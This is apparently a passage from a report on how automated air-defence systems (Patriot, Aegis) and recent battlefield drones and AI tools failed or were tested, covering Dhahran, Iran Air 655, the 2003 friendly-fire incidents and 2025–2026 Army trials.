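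Other central checks on military AI are also short of staff. By February 2026, the Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*).

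## Patriot and Aegis: automated air defence in the hands of its crews

Unlike the Sergeant York, the computerized air-defence systems Patriot and Aegis have been used in war. The US Army's Patriot protects troops, bases and cities with guided missiles, and the Navy's Aegis protects ships. In 1988 the crew of an Aegis cruiser shot down an airliner that the computer had tracked correctly. In 1991 a Patriot battery failed to intercept a missile because its clock had fallen a third of a second behind. In 2003 Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft after the computer wrongly reported missiles. Somebody had noticed a relevant weakness before each of these incidents.

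### What the computer does and what it leaves to people

A Patriot battery has a radar, a control station and eight launchers. Its computer turns radar echoes into tracks and classifies each object by how it flies, for instance as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. Patriot uses *identification friend or foe* (IFF) to recognize friendly aircraft. This radio system sends a coded signal and waits for a reply from equipment on the aircraft.

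Patriot's crew can run it in semi-automatic mode, where an operator must authorize firing, or in automatic mode, where it fires unless an operator stops it. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, began working on Patriot in the late 1970s. He writes in *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) that one of the contractor's engineers told him the logic of the automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for stopping Soviet nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Safeguard's designers could accept a high risk of error because they were planning for nuclear war, but Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where many ordinary aircraft fly.

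Hawley's early studies suggested that the automatic mode was unsuitable against aircraft because its rules handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use that mode. But ballistic missiles arrive too fast for a person to control each step of an engagement, so crews needed the automatic mode once the Army had adapted Patriot to shoot at them. In that mode, crews had few chances to influence what the computer did.

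On an Aegis cruiser, the computer gives every contact a track number and can handle much of the work from tracking to firing. In 1988 the captain and his senior officers followed the tracks as symbols on four large screens, which could show course and speed but not current altitude. Altitude appeared as a number on a small text display at each console. The crew still had to decide what kind of aircraft a symbol represented.

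### The clock at Dhahran

The Army designed Patriot to shoot at Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles in Europe, and expected crews to move it every few hours so the enemy could not find it. In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriots stayed in one place for days to guard cities, ports and airfields against Iraqi Scuds, ballistic missiles that flew two and a half times as fast as the fastest targets Patriot was originally designed to hit.

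To follow a Scud, the computer predicted where the missile would be at the next radar detection and ignored everything outside the range gate, a small region around that point. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time of the last detection. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traces the failure to how the computer handled time.

The clock counted tenths of a second as whole numbers, which the computer then had to convert into seconds. It did this in registers with room for only 24 binary digits. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so the conversion lost a tiny remainder. GAO's figures imply a loss of about 0.000000095 seconds for every tenth of a second counted. An hour contains 36,000 tenths, so after *t* hours the calculated time was behind by

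error = 36,000 × *t* × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.0034 × *t* seconds

The range gate was then off target by roughly this error multiplied by the target's speed.

| Hours of continuous running | Error in calculated time (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (metres) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

Patriot could no longer track a Scud once the range gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours. By 100 hours the shift was five times that limit. (These distances assume a target moving at about 2,000 metres a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the shift after 100 hours would be about 575 metres, still far too much.)

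The same error was harmless in the job Patriot was built for. After four hours, a target at the original top speed of 1,500 miles an hour would have been about nine metres from its predicted position. The Mark 14 torpedo's depth error had also stayed small until the weapon went faster. Leaving a Patriot switched on for a day and then checking its range gate would probably have exposed the fault before the war, but its developers did not expect anyone to run it for that long.

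A crew had little chance of seeing the problem just by watching the screen. Patriot had no built-in data recorder, and American commanders refused to attach portable ones because they feared the recorders might shut the system down unexpectedly. Israeli commanders did attach them, and gave the recordings from their field units to the US Army. On 11 February 1991, the Patriot Project Office in Huntsville, Alabama, received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after eight hours.

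The project office confirmed the fault quickly and released a corrected version of the software on 16 February. But its officials assumed that the Israelis were unusual in running Patriot for eight hours or more at a time. They did not calculate how long the system could run before the error made it useless, although they could have done so by simple proportion.

On 21 February, the office warned Patriot users that "very long run times" could shift the range gate, and said that new software was on its way. It gave no limit on run time because officials presumed that nobody would run a battery long enough for it to lose its targets.

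Four days later, a Scud flew towards Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. Alpha Battery, which was assigned to protect the air base there, had been running for more than 100 hours, so its crew cannot have restarted it after the day of the warning. The battery did not engage the Scud, which hit an army barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. The new software reached Dhahran the next day. Army officials blamed the delay on the difficulty of arranging air and ground transport in wartime.

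The delay in transporting the new software is understandable, but crews could have avoided the fault without it. Restarting the computer reset its clock to zero and took 60 to 90 seconds. The project office could have told crews to restart every eight hours, which would have taken each battery out of action for less than five minutes a day. The office knew the failure had occurred, but it misjudged how its users worked and so gave them a warning they could not act on.

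A working range gate might not have saved the barracks. According to Slate's *How good are those Patriot missiles?* (2003), the Army first claimed that Patriots had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds, then lowered its estimate to 79 percent over Saudi Arabia and 40 percent over Israel. A later GAO study estimated that Patriots destroyed 9 percent of the Scuds they engaged, and the Israeli military estimated 2 percent. *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, 1999) describes the public argument over these figures as unprecedented in scale.

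### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. Iranian fighters used the same airport, and the United States had warned its ships to expect an attack around the Fourth of July. Seven minutes after take-off, two missiles from *Vincennes* hit the airliner and killed all 290 people aboard.

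Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air* (1988). His team compared the cruiser's data tapes with the crew's testimony.

| | What the tapes and other records showed | What the crew reported |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude | Climbing steadily, to 13,500 feet when the missiles hit | Falling during the last minute |
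| IFF reply | Mode III, which civilian aircraft use | Also Mode II, with a code the crew linked to Iranian F-14 fighters |
| Course | Inside its 20-mile-wide airway, a few miles off the centre line | Out of the airway and moving to attack |

The IFF mistake has a plausible mechanical cause. An operator had pointed the IFF equipment at Bandar Abbas, and its setting did not automatically follow departing aircraft. Atmospheric conditions that day carried signals unusually far, so the equipment may have picked up a military aircraft at the airport. The military code appeared only once, but an operator announced an F-14. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else questioned the label.

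The altitude mistake is stranger. The captain, Will Rogers, received correct altitude reports until the airliner was about 15 miles away. Then an operator began calling out that it was descending, and by the end he was shouting. The display at his station would have shown the altitude rising. Rogers's main adviser on air defence had the same figures on his console but passed on the report without checking them. The decision to fire came only 20 to 30 seconds after the first report of a descent.

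Fogarty called in a psychiatrist and a physiologist, who suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which an operator already convinced that a fighter is attacking may reject evidence that doesn't fit. Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. General George Crist, who headed US Central Command, thought the last one might have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought altitude was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was approaching at five or six miles a minute and had not answered any radio warning. Both believed Rogers had acted reasonably on what he knew.

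The computer had the right altitude, but the crew believed a colleague instead, which was almost the opposite of automation bias. The adviser told investigators that he had relied on people he knew to be dependable and that figures alone meant little to him at that moment, so telling him to trust machines less would not have helped.

### Whose mistake was it?

Crowe concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. But he recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and asked for more work on the displays so that a captain could pick out crucial information quickly.

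Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, a study of software in military accidents, puts much more of the blame on the displays and the way the Navy bought them. He interviewed Matt Jaffe, who worked on Aegis in the mid-1970s for RCA, its main contractor. Jaffe had served in the Vietnam War on ships with earlier systems of this kind and wanted the display to show how fast an aircraft's altitude was changing. He recalls screaming at his boss about it. RCA's managers had some reasonable objections. The display had little space, operators already had too much to read, and the width of the radar beam could make the calculated rate unreliable. Jaffe's supervisor also said the Navy had never asked for it.

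Without this indicator, an operator had to compare two altitudes read at different times. The tapes suggest that the airliner was climbing at roughly 1,500 feet a minute. In the 20 to 30 seconds that mattered, it would have climbed 500 to 750 feet, a small change to notice in a five-digit number while the ship was heeling over in a gun battle.

The critics have also proposed other explanations for the reported descent. One is that the operator mistook the falling distance for a falling altitude. Kristen Dotterway, a naval officer, proposed another in a 1992 thesis. She argued that Aegis had automatically replaced the airliner's original track number, 4474, with 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. The computer then matched 4474 to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier, so anyone who asked for the altitude of 4474 would have been given that of the descending Navy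 aircraft. The official summary gives the airliner the number 4131 from its first detection, so Dotterway's account remains a reconstruction. If it is correct, an alert whenever the computer changed a track number would have been a simple precaution.

Ding counted more than 70 references to Captain Rogers in the official report and none to RCA. The criticism is fair, because the inquiry was meant to explain how a ship with accurate data shot down an airliner. But better displays might not have prevented this, because Rogers's adviser did not look at the number in front of him, and Rogers himself was using his large screen to follow the gunboats. Crist noted another weakness in how the crew was organized. For operations in the Gulf, Rogers had moved his best air-defence officer to sit beside him, which left an inexperienced officer in the post that was supposed to double-check the operators'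 reports.

### Build a little, test a little

The Navy developed Aegis without the rush of the Sergeant York programme. Rear Admiral Wayne Meyer, who ran the Aegis programme from 1970 to 1983, had the motto "build a little, test a little, learn a lot". The Navy tested the radar on land and then on an old test ship, *Norton Sound*, before the first Aegis cruiser went to sea. Engineers also assembled a ship's combat system on land at Moorestown, New Jersey, to find faults before installing it in a hull.

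The software that crews used was developed much less gradually. Jaffe told Ding that RCA wrote a document specifying what the software should do and sent it to the Navy, which responded with one meeting of a few hours. This is the *waterfall* method, in which developers finish the requirements, then the design, then the code, and users mostly try the result near the end. The Navy officers who commented on Aegis were senior project managers, and according to Jaffe they had never operated such a system. So the programme tested its engineering in small steps but gave future crews little say over what they would see on their screens.

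Later tests did not recreate the situation aboard *Vincennes* either. GAO's *Weapons Testing* (1988) examined the operational tests of six weapon systems, including the version of Aegis for a new class of destroyers. GAO finished its fieldwork in March 1988, before *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, so the incident could not have influenced what it looked for. It found that testers had failed to put crews under realistic stress in five of the six cases, including Aegis. Ding cites GAO's findings that the simulated attacks in the Aegis tests came only from a predictable area, and that the crew could tell an attack was about to start when other aircraft left.

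Crews in the tests knew that the next aircraft was an attacker, so they never had to decide whether it was an airliner. In the notation used for earlier cases, *p* was zero for the failure of mistaking an airliner for an attacker. The tests could show whether Aegis would hit what its crew fired at, but a captain in the Persian Gulf, which 18 commercial air routes crossed, also needed to know when not to fire.

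GAO thought such tests generally made weapons look better than they would be in combat. A Newsweek investigation that Ding cites suggests a motive in the case of Aegis, since the Navy feared Congress would stop funding the programme if it failed its sea trials.

### Three incidents in eleven days

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots did well against the weapons they were there to stop. Nine Iraqi ballistic missiles threatened areas under their protection. Patriots engaged all nine, almost certainly stopped them all, and prevented any damage or deaths. But three incidents involved friendly aircraft:

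- On 23 March, a Patriot shot down a British Tornado that the computer had classified as an anti-radiation missile. Both crew members died. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide.
- On 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot took it for an enemy battery and destroyed the radar with a missile, but nobody was hurt.
- On 2 April, a Patriot shot down a US Navy F-18 while firing at a ballistic missile that did not exist. The pilot died.

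In response to the first incident, Hawley writes, commanders ordered batteries to keep their launchers on standby. The computer could stay in automatic mode, but it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. This was meant to give people a chance to check the target again. The last incident occurred on 2 April, when radar interference produced a false missile track. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. There was no missile to intercept, and the interceptor's own seeker, which guides it in the last part of its flight, homed in on the F-18.

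An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the shot. Hawley thought this unfair. The officer had either not known or had forgotten under pressure that his order would release an automatic weapon. Perrow had warned that safety devices can create new ways for a system to fail, and here a safety device caused the weapon to fire when the officer had only given an order to get ready.

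The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Secretary of Defense, identified three shortcomings. Mode IV, the type of IFF the military used, had performed very poorly. Air-defence systems shared so little information that a Patriot battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq there were nine enemy missiles and 41,000 sorties by friendly aircraft.

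Because friendly sorties far outnumbered enemy missiles, a crew could have a very accurate computer and still have good reason to doubt it whenever it reported a missile. Suppose Patriot recognized every missile and mistook only one friendly sortie in a thousand for a missile. It would then report nine real missiles and 41 false ones, so more than four out of five of its missile warnings would be wrong. With one mistake in ten thousand sorties, there would still be four false warnings for every nine real ones. Patriots actually shot down one friendly aircraft for about every 20,000 sorties, but by Hawley's count two of their eleven engagements hit friendly aircraft.

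### The warnings before 2003

The main weaknesses were already known. Pilots had complained that Patriot radars regularly locked on to them. The Defense Science Board reported that Mode IV had performed poorly in many training exercises, and said it was puzzled that the problem had never received enough support for a lasting fix. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot might misidentify an aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, as it did with the Tornado. Ding, citing the defence analyst Paul Scharre, reports that the Army neither corrected this fault nor included it in crews' training.

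Hawley had given a more general warning. Crews first used the automatic mode in combat during the Gulf War, and there were unconfirmed reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. In 1992 he wrote a paper on what research about people and automation implied for air defence, and urged the Army's system and training developers to be careful with that mode. He says he "got nowhere". After the accidents he gave the paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry, and one of the inquiry's technical specialists told him that he had predicted everything in the paper. This is Hawley's own recollection, but the Defense Science Board independently reached a similar conclusion, that the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

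The Army did not act partly because Patriot had appeared to succeed in 1991. Hawley writes that the Army was very pleased with Patriot after the Gulf War, grew complacent and began to rely on the automatic mode without good reason. It then reduced its crews' experience and training. The claim that Patriot had intercepted 45 of 47 Scuds would have been a strong argument against more caution. By the time the Army lowered its figures, it had already begun to treat the automatic mode as proven.

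The timing of the tests was another obstacle, because Patriot's software also followed the waterfall method, which left little time or money to act on the results. Hawley told Ding about an early control panel so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. User tests revealed this, but the Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent so much on it.

IFF also depended on equipment in the aircraft of several services and countries, as well as in Patriot, so the Army could not have repaired it alone. This may partly answer the board's puzzle. Such a fault is also easy to tolerate in an exercise, because a pilot "shot down" by mistake is unharmed. But neither cost nor shared responsibility explains why the Army failed to tell crews that Patriot was known to confuse aircraft with anti-radiation missiles, which would have taken only one lesson.

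Ding thinks waterfall development is the common cause of the *Vincennes* and Patriot accidents. He criticizes the theories of normal accidents and high-reliability organizations for covering only the period after a system enters use. He accepts that Perrow's theory of normal accidents fits the F-18 shootdown well, because Patriot radars working close together could produce false tracks that would have been hard to foresee. It fits the Tornado shootdown less well, since the Army knew about the relevant faults.

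Ding gives the American evacuation of Kabul in 2021 as an example of a better method. An Air Force software unit called Kessel Run had built the flight-scheduling tool by repeatedly trying versions with its users. When the tool began to fail under the load, the unit repaired it within 12 hours, while users told the team what they needed. By comparison, the correction at Dhahran arrived 15 days after the Israeli data reached Huntsville. But updating a planning tool is much easier than delivering software to missile batteries in a war, and Ding notes that the evacuation was a single mission. He also doubts that constant updating would suit a system like nuclear command and control.

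### Training people to doubt a machine

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who led the Army's air-defence branch, asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right moment after "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His question led to an Army Research Laboratory inquiry. Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports that Vane was worried about "unwarranted trust in automation", crews' lack of vigilance, and their poor grasp of what their displays showed.

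Hawley, who led the laboratory's work, doubts that an army can get vigilance simply by demanding it. In automatic mode, operators supervise the weapon instead of controlling it. People are bad at watching for rare events over long periods, and someone who has not been following the situation closely needs time to understand it before stepping in. The crew that fired on the Tornado had a minute to do so. Hawley concludes that an automated weapon supervised by a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic.

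Hawley also rejects the common belief that automation reduces the need for skill. Patriot crews had to know how the computer reached its classifications to tell when it might be wrong. But their training consisted largely of rote drills, which qualified them to join the crew rotation but taught them little about ambiguous cases. He recommends practice on difficult cases, as in RAND's air-defence simulations of the 1950s, to teach operators when to trust the system and when to check it.

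Ding is less hopeful about training. He argues that even an expert crew could have done little in the time available, because the faulty IFF left it without the information to overrule the computer. This is persuasive for the Tornado, but the F-18 is a better case for Hawley, since an officer who fully understood the automatic mode would have known what his order would do. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, compares Patriot with Aegis to illustrate bias that comes from an organization's policies and procedures. On this view, the Patriot crews believed the computer because the Army had taught them to, not because they were unusually gullible.

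More human control is not always safer. Hawley himself supports a high degree of automation against a large salvo of ballistic missiles, which would overwhelm people trying to approve every shot. After the second shoot-down in 2003, the Air Force, which had authority over Patriot's operations, forbade batteries to fire without its specific permission. Hawley points out that batteries often have too little time to get permission before a ballistic missile lands, so the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot needed to stop.

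The Army changed its training afterwards. It accepted that the system is sometimes wrong, added checks on decisions to fire, and used incidents like those of 2003 to teach crews to question the computer's classifications. But in 2017 Hawley found that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became experts. In operational tests of new Patriot software, crews kept making the same kind of mistake, especially when events departed from the script.

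## Soldier-run trials of drones and battlefield AI, 2023 to 2026

Unlike Patriot crews, who received a finished system and had little say over it, soldiers now get drones and AI tools that companies are still developing, and they often try them before anyone has completed a formal test. Kreps identifies four ways these tools reach the battlefield. Senior leaders sponsor and fund a programme, units try a tool during an exercise, soldiers start using a commercial product without official approval (which she calls "shadow" adoption), or developers keep changing an approved system while units are fighting with it. The route affects who can first notice a failure and whether that person can get it fixed.

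### Sanctioned programmes and the Shadow drone

A programme with senior support can move quickly. Maven went from training its first algorithms to live use in under a year. The Pentagon's Replicator programme, however, set out in 2023 to deliver thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025 and had delivered only hundreds of drones by then, according to Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*. Most were Switchblades, small flying munitions that cost about $100,000 each. The Switchblade underperformed in Ukraine, which Steckler blames on limited early testing that had not prepared it for heavy jamming.

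Steckler's most telling example is a programme he knew first-hand as an Army aviation officer. In 2014 the Army began pairing Apache attack helicopters with Shadow reconnaissance drones. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in wind and rain that an Apache could handle, and busy helicopter crews had little attention to spare for it. Units started leaving their Shadows behind when they went to war, but the Army kept the programme going until 2025. In 2021 it named Steckler's squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. The Army was still publishing papers praising the idea months after announcing that the programme would end.

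This is one participant's account, but units probably would not have left a useful drone at home. The crews recognized the failure years before the Army corrected it. They had no good way to tell senior leaders, and officers who reported success were more likely to be promoted.

### Ten days at Fort Irwin

Exercises are Kreps's second route. The US Army's largest recent exercise was Project Convergence Capstone 6, held at Fort Irwin in the Mojave Desert from 20 to 29 July 2026. More than 9,700 people took part, according to the Army's own account, *Project Convergence-Capstone 6* (Borgeson, 2026). A normal training rotation there involves about 4,000 soldiers. The Army mainly tested Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that combines communications, shared data and AI tools for commanders. The exercise also included more than 90 other developing technologies, according to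 *Soldiers employ NGC2 during Project Convergence Capstone 6* (Lee, 2026).

Like the Fleet Problems of the 1920s, the exercise set two forces against each other and let them make their own decisions. The 4th Infantry Division fought the Blackhorse Regiment, which plays the enemy at Fort Irwin year-round. A colonel who helped run the event told Borgeson that the Army had allowed more free play because its earlier, strictly controlled experiments sometimes gave too little feedback on whether a system could survive combat. Contractors could not enter the training area, so the soldiers had to make the equipment work themselves.

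Some of the technology worked well. DefenseScoop's *More reach, more to carry, more to learn* (2026) describes a scout platoon hiding in a valley after losing two of its armoured vehicles. The platoon launched a drone from a corner and "destroyed" passing vehicles without showing itself. The squadron's commander, Lieutenant Colonel Shawn Scott, found that new data-sharing tools cut by two thirds the time he needed to plan a mission and pass on orders.

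The drones performed badly in the heat, which came close to 110 degrees Fahrenheit (43 Celsius) and at one point reached 50.5 Celsius, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *10,000 troops test drones, AI in Mojave exercise* (2026). The Wall Street Journal published the most critical account, which 凤凰网's *奔向AI战争的美军，掉线了？* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, retells at length. Servers overheated, and batteries ran flat and would not recharge. Soldiers soaked T-shirts in iced water and draped them over failing antennas. Sergeant Ramontez Bennett was flying a Bolt-M, an Anduril attack drone that was supposed to circle in the air but had to land because of the sun. He said a gust of wind could drive it into a hillside and that it lost its signal behind the peaks.

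Scouts learned by experiment how many batteries to carry, because nobody had told them. On their first day, they tried to carry one drone, its case and 11 batteries up to an observation post, and were exhausted. No specification would have revealed this problem with weight. After that, they left the case behind and took two batteries. They also learned to put their antenna some distance from the post, in case the enemy traced its signal, and to fly above the reach of the jammers.

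### Equipment failures and autonomy failures

Almost everything that went wrong with the drones would have gone wrong with a remote-controlled aircraft that had no AI. The Journal reported that the soldiers flew the drones without full autonomy or AI assistance, and for no more than half of their maximum flight time. Some of the drones could track a target automatically or fly home after losing contact, but the soldier watching the video had to find the target and decide whether to strike it.

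The exercise was therefore a poor test of machine judgement. If a person identifies every target, the exercise cannot show whether the software would mistake a friendly truck for an enemy one.

A smaller trial in Alaska came closer to testing autonomy. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, tested attack drones from two companies under jamming. UAS Vision's *Jammed and Confused* reports that one drone repeatedly failed to find its target and crashed into a hill. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and caught fire. A drone that loses its signal has to rely on its own navigation and recognition, so jamming exposes software faults that a pilot would otherwise compensate for.

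At Fort Irwin, monitoring tools rather than soldiers found the clearest software problem. The tools detected that one application on the command network was behaving oddly and isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had tampered with it, according to Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026). A soldier looking at a map on a tablet would have had little chance of spotting the problem. Soldiers also did not always know what their equipment was connected to. Anduril said that the Bolt-M was linked to the network, but no soldier whom DefenseScoop interviewed said that the drones were on it.

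### Could cheaper tests have found these faults?

The Army expected heat to cause trouble at Project Convergence in the Mojave Desert. About a week before the exercise, its director, Lieutenant General Michael McCurry, mentioned a recent temperature of 106 degrees, and an Army acquisition official said he anticipated feedback on housing and cooling (Breaking Defense, *Project Convergence to stress-test next-gen comms gear in sweltering Mojave Desert*, 2026). The 25th Infantry Division had already found in Hawaii that drones which had passed tests elsewhere did not last in 100-degree heat and salty air, its senior enlisted soldier said at the Army's annual gathering in Washington (Briefly, *US Army soldiers put drones to the test in the Pacific*).

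The Army had held its earlier large trials in easier weather. The previous capstone exercise was also at Fort Irwin, but in March 2025 (photograph in U.S. Army, *Army announces Project Convergence-Capstone 6*, 2026). In May 2026 the 4th Infantry Division tested its network in dry, rugged country in Colorado, where it was much cooler than in the Mojave in July.

Anduril told the Journal that it had tested its drone in both high and low temperatures, which need not contradict the soldiers' account. Bennett found that the Bolt-M overheated when it hovered for a long time looking for targets, and that keeping it moving helped. Moving air carries heat away, so a drone might pass a short test flight in hot weather and still fail in a long hover under strong sun. Anduril may not have tested heat, strong sun and a long hover together.

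If it had, a few flights would have been enough. If a drone overheats on half of its long hovers in such conditions, five hovers, which one crew could fly in an afternoon, would have about a 97 percent chance (1 − 0.5^5) of revealing the problem.

The loss of signal behind ridges needed no flight at all to predict. The drones' radio links work best with a clear line between antenna and drone. If a ridge at distance *a* rises to a height *h* above the antenna, a drone at distance *b* beyond it has to fly higher than

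*h* × *b*/*a*

to stay in view. With a ridge 100 metres high and one kilometre away, a drone four kilometres away must be at least 400 metres above the antenna. If the soldiers carry the antenna 80 metres up a nearby hill, at the same distance from the ridge, the ridge rises only 20 metres above it. The drone can then come down to 160 metres above the valley floor. The scouts reached the same solution by climbing hills with a tripod, though they knew that moving might give away their position.

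| Problem at Fort Irwin | What failed | A cheaper way to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Drone overheats while hovering | Cooling | Long hovers on a hot, sunny day |
| Batteries will not recharge | Power supply | Charging them outdoors in summer |
| Signal drops behind ridges | Radio link | A map and the formula above |
| Jamming disturbs the video | Radio link | A small range with a jammer |
| Gusts push the drone off course | Airframe and flight control | Flights on a windy day, well clear of hills |
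| Scouts cannot carry all the batteries | Size of the load | A march with full packs |
| Drone takes ten minutes to launch | Disputed | A stopwatch and a newly trained crew |

A large exercise is still useful for finding out how problems combine. Five small drones flying as a swarm had to turn back when three helicopters entered the same airspace, carrying senior officials who had come to watch the technology. An army at war also has to keep its drones, helicopters and shells out of one another's way, which is hard to rehearse with one crew on a small range. Producing heavy traffic on the command network also required a large exercise. *Simulated threat environment pushes the Army's NGC2 network to its limits* (Borgeson, 2026) describes how a team of more than 100 people added messages from simulated units to those from real ones.

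### Operator error or malfunction?

One of the drones at Fort Irwin, made by Theiss UAV Solutions, took ten minutes to launch even after its batteries had charged. Ukrainian soldiers can launch a drone of similar size in less than a minute. The company's founder told the Journal that three minutes was normal. He suggested that the crew might have lacked training, that another company's radio might have failed, or that the batteries might have deteriorated, since the drone was more than three years old. Teledyne FLIR, the maker of the Rogue 1, doubted a soldier's report that its drone took up to ten minutes to assemble. A spokesman said the company had very little time to train the operators.

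Keeping contractors away made this argument harder to settle. It also made the trial more realistic, because an engineer who quietly fixes a drone between flights hides the fault. The best remedy is probably to keep the engineers out and record what the machine does. The Army's test command did this for the network. When a soldier complained about an application, evaluators checked the complaint against the system's digital logs to find the cause. But the command concentrated on NGC2. For the drones, observers collected soldiers' comments, which alone cannot show whether a battery was old or a crew had skipped a step.

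Anduril gave soldiers a sheet of instructions for dealing with an overheating Bolt-M and said it was speeding up changes to the drone's software and cooling. An Army technology adviser told the Journal that one purpose of the exercise was to check salesmen's promises. A senior defence official said the exercise had exposed defects in augmented-reality headsets, for which three companies hold contracts worth more than $100 million each. The official was unsure whether the Army would continue with the headsets, but an Army spokesman said the project was on schedule.

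Senior leaders called the exercise a success on the day it ended and expected to send parts of the NGC2 network to more units. Nearly two weeks later, the test command was still analyzing the results. Axios' *Army turns "the dials up" on next-gen networking in California desert* (2026) reports that commanders were especially pleased with the shared picture of where friendly and enemy forces were. Their judgment may well have been sound, since they had just used the network for nine days in the exercise. But according to DefenseScoop's *project convergence* page, III Armored Corps began to receive basic NGC2 equipment within about two months. That left little time to act on any problems in the data.

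### Smaller trials by single units

The 25th Infantry Division, based in Hawaii, has tested many small drones, including some it prints itself. After experiments in the Philippines, one of its brigade commanders, Colonel Dave Lamborn, concluded that squads should not have their own drones because squad leaders already have to control their teams, look after their weapons and shoot straight. *No drones for Army squads, teams, 25th Infantry Division leader says* (Seck, 2025) reports that Lamborn told a panel in Washington that the lowest level with drones should be the platoon, which has about three dozen soldiers. This would also reduce the number of batteries and charging stations, which had been a great challenge in the jungle.

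A laboratory could hardly have made this finding, because it came from a real unit whose already busy members received one more device while trying to do their whole job at once. It also pointed to the battery trouble seen at Fort Irwin nine months later. It is less certain that platoons are the right level for everyone. A brigadier general from the 101st Airborne Division, whose brigades have 300 to 400 drones for up to 5,000 soldiers, thought the limit depended on current technology. His commanders have to choose between flying in ammunition and flying in batteries. *Could the Army's light squad vehicle power battlefield drones?* (Williams, 2026) reports that one of the division's brigades has since used its light squad vehicles to keep its drones charged, an option that a unit travelling on foot through jungle does not have.

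In August 2026 the 20th Engineer Brigade ran Project Sandhills, a two-week trial at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, of ways to clear a path through obstacles and mines with fewer soldiers in danger. Oliverio (2026), in *How autonomous weapons are changing the way brigades fight*, lists driverless trucks, robots carrying breaching charges, drone swarms, mine detectors and an anti-drone gun turret that fired only with a person's authorization. This time soldiers and developers worked side by side, according to Allums (2026), in *XVIII Airborne Corps Tests Emerging Autonomous Attritable Systems for Today’s Battlefield*. A developer standing next to the operator can see at once whether someone pressed the wrong button. But because the soldiers had developers to help them, Sandhills was a weaker test than Fort Irwin of what a unit could do alone.

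In July, a month before the Sandhills trial, the Army chose four companies to build prototypes for autonomous breaching. The trial came too late to influence that choice, but soldiers' findings could still affect the designs before the Army assesses the prototypes, which it plans to do in early 2027.

Central testers can repeat a trial more times than most units can. In September 2026 the military's Northern Command held Falcon Peak, a trial of defences against small drones, at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona. According to *What's unique about Northcom's Falcon Peak 26.2 counter-drone exercise* (Vincent, 2026), at least 20 companies took part, with 15 to 30 opportunities to intercept a drone. If a defence fails once in ten attempts on average, the chance of seeing at least one failure is 79 percent in 15 attempts and 96 percent in 30. If it fails once in a hundred, the chances are only 14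 and 26 percent.

All the companies at Falcon Peak had to feed their data into Lattice, Anduril's command software, which also served as the common standard for judging them. This made the results easier to compare. But if Lattice showed a drone in the wrong position, every product that relied on it could repeat the error, and the scores might not show it. The range's own radars and cameras would be a sensible way to check for such errors.

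### Drone boats off California

In May 2025, more than a dozen drone boats failed during a US Navy exercise off California. Sailors warned of safety violations and possible loss of life. A Wall Street Journal investigation of Anduril made the episode public that year, and TechCrunch's *Anduril's autonomous weapons stumble in tests and combat, WSJ reports* summarizes the investigation.

So many failures in one exercise suggest a common cause. If each of thirty boats had an independent one in ten chance of breaking down, more than a dozen would fail in only about two exercises out of a million. A problem with shared software, a shared radio link or the way all the boats were set up is much more likely than a dozen separate engine faults. A fleet of identical autonomous boats is therefore more likely to stop all at once than a fleet with a separate crew on each boat. Testing one boat many times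 may miss a fault that appears only when many boats operate together.

The same investigation described failures that were discovered in other ways. A mechanical fault damaged the engine of Fury, Anduril's uncrewed jet fighter, during a ground test, and a test of the company's Anvil counter-drone system started a 22-acre fire in Oregon. Failures do the least harm at this stage, before anyone has to depend on the equipment. In Ukraine, by contrast, front-line soldiers of the SBU security service found that Anduril's Altius attack drones crashed and missed their targets, and stopped using them in 2024.

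Two years later, an Altius-600 searched for targets in the Fort Irwin exercise until someone directed it towards one. Anduril had plenty of time to improve the drone in between, but finding a target in the Mojave does not show that it would now hit one in Ukraine.

### Ukraine's exchange between users and developers

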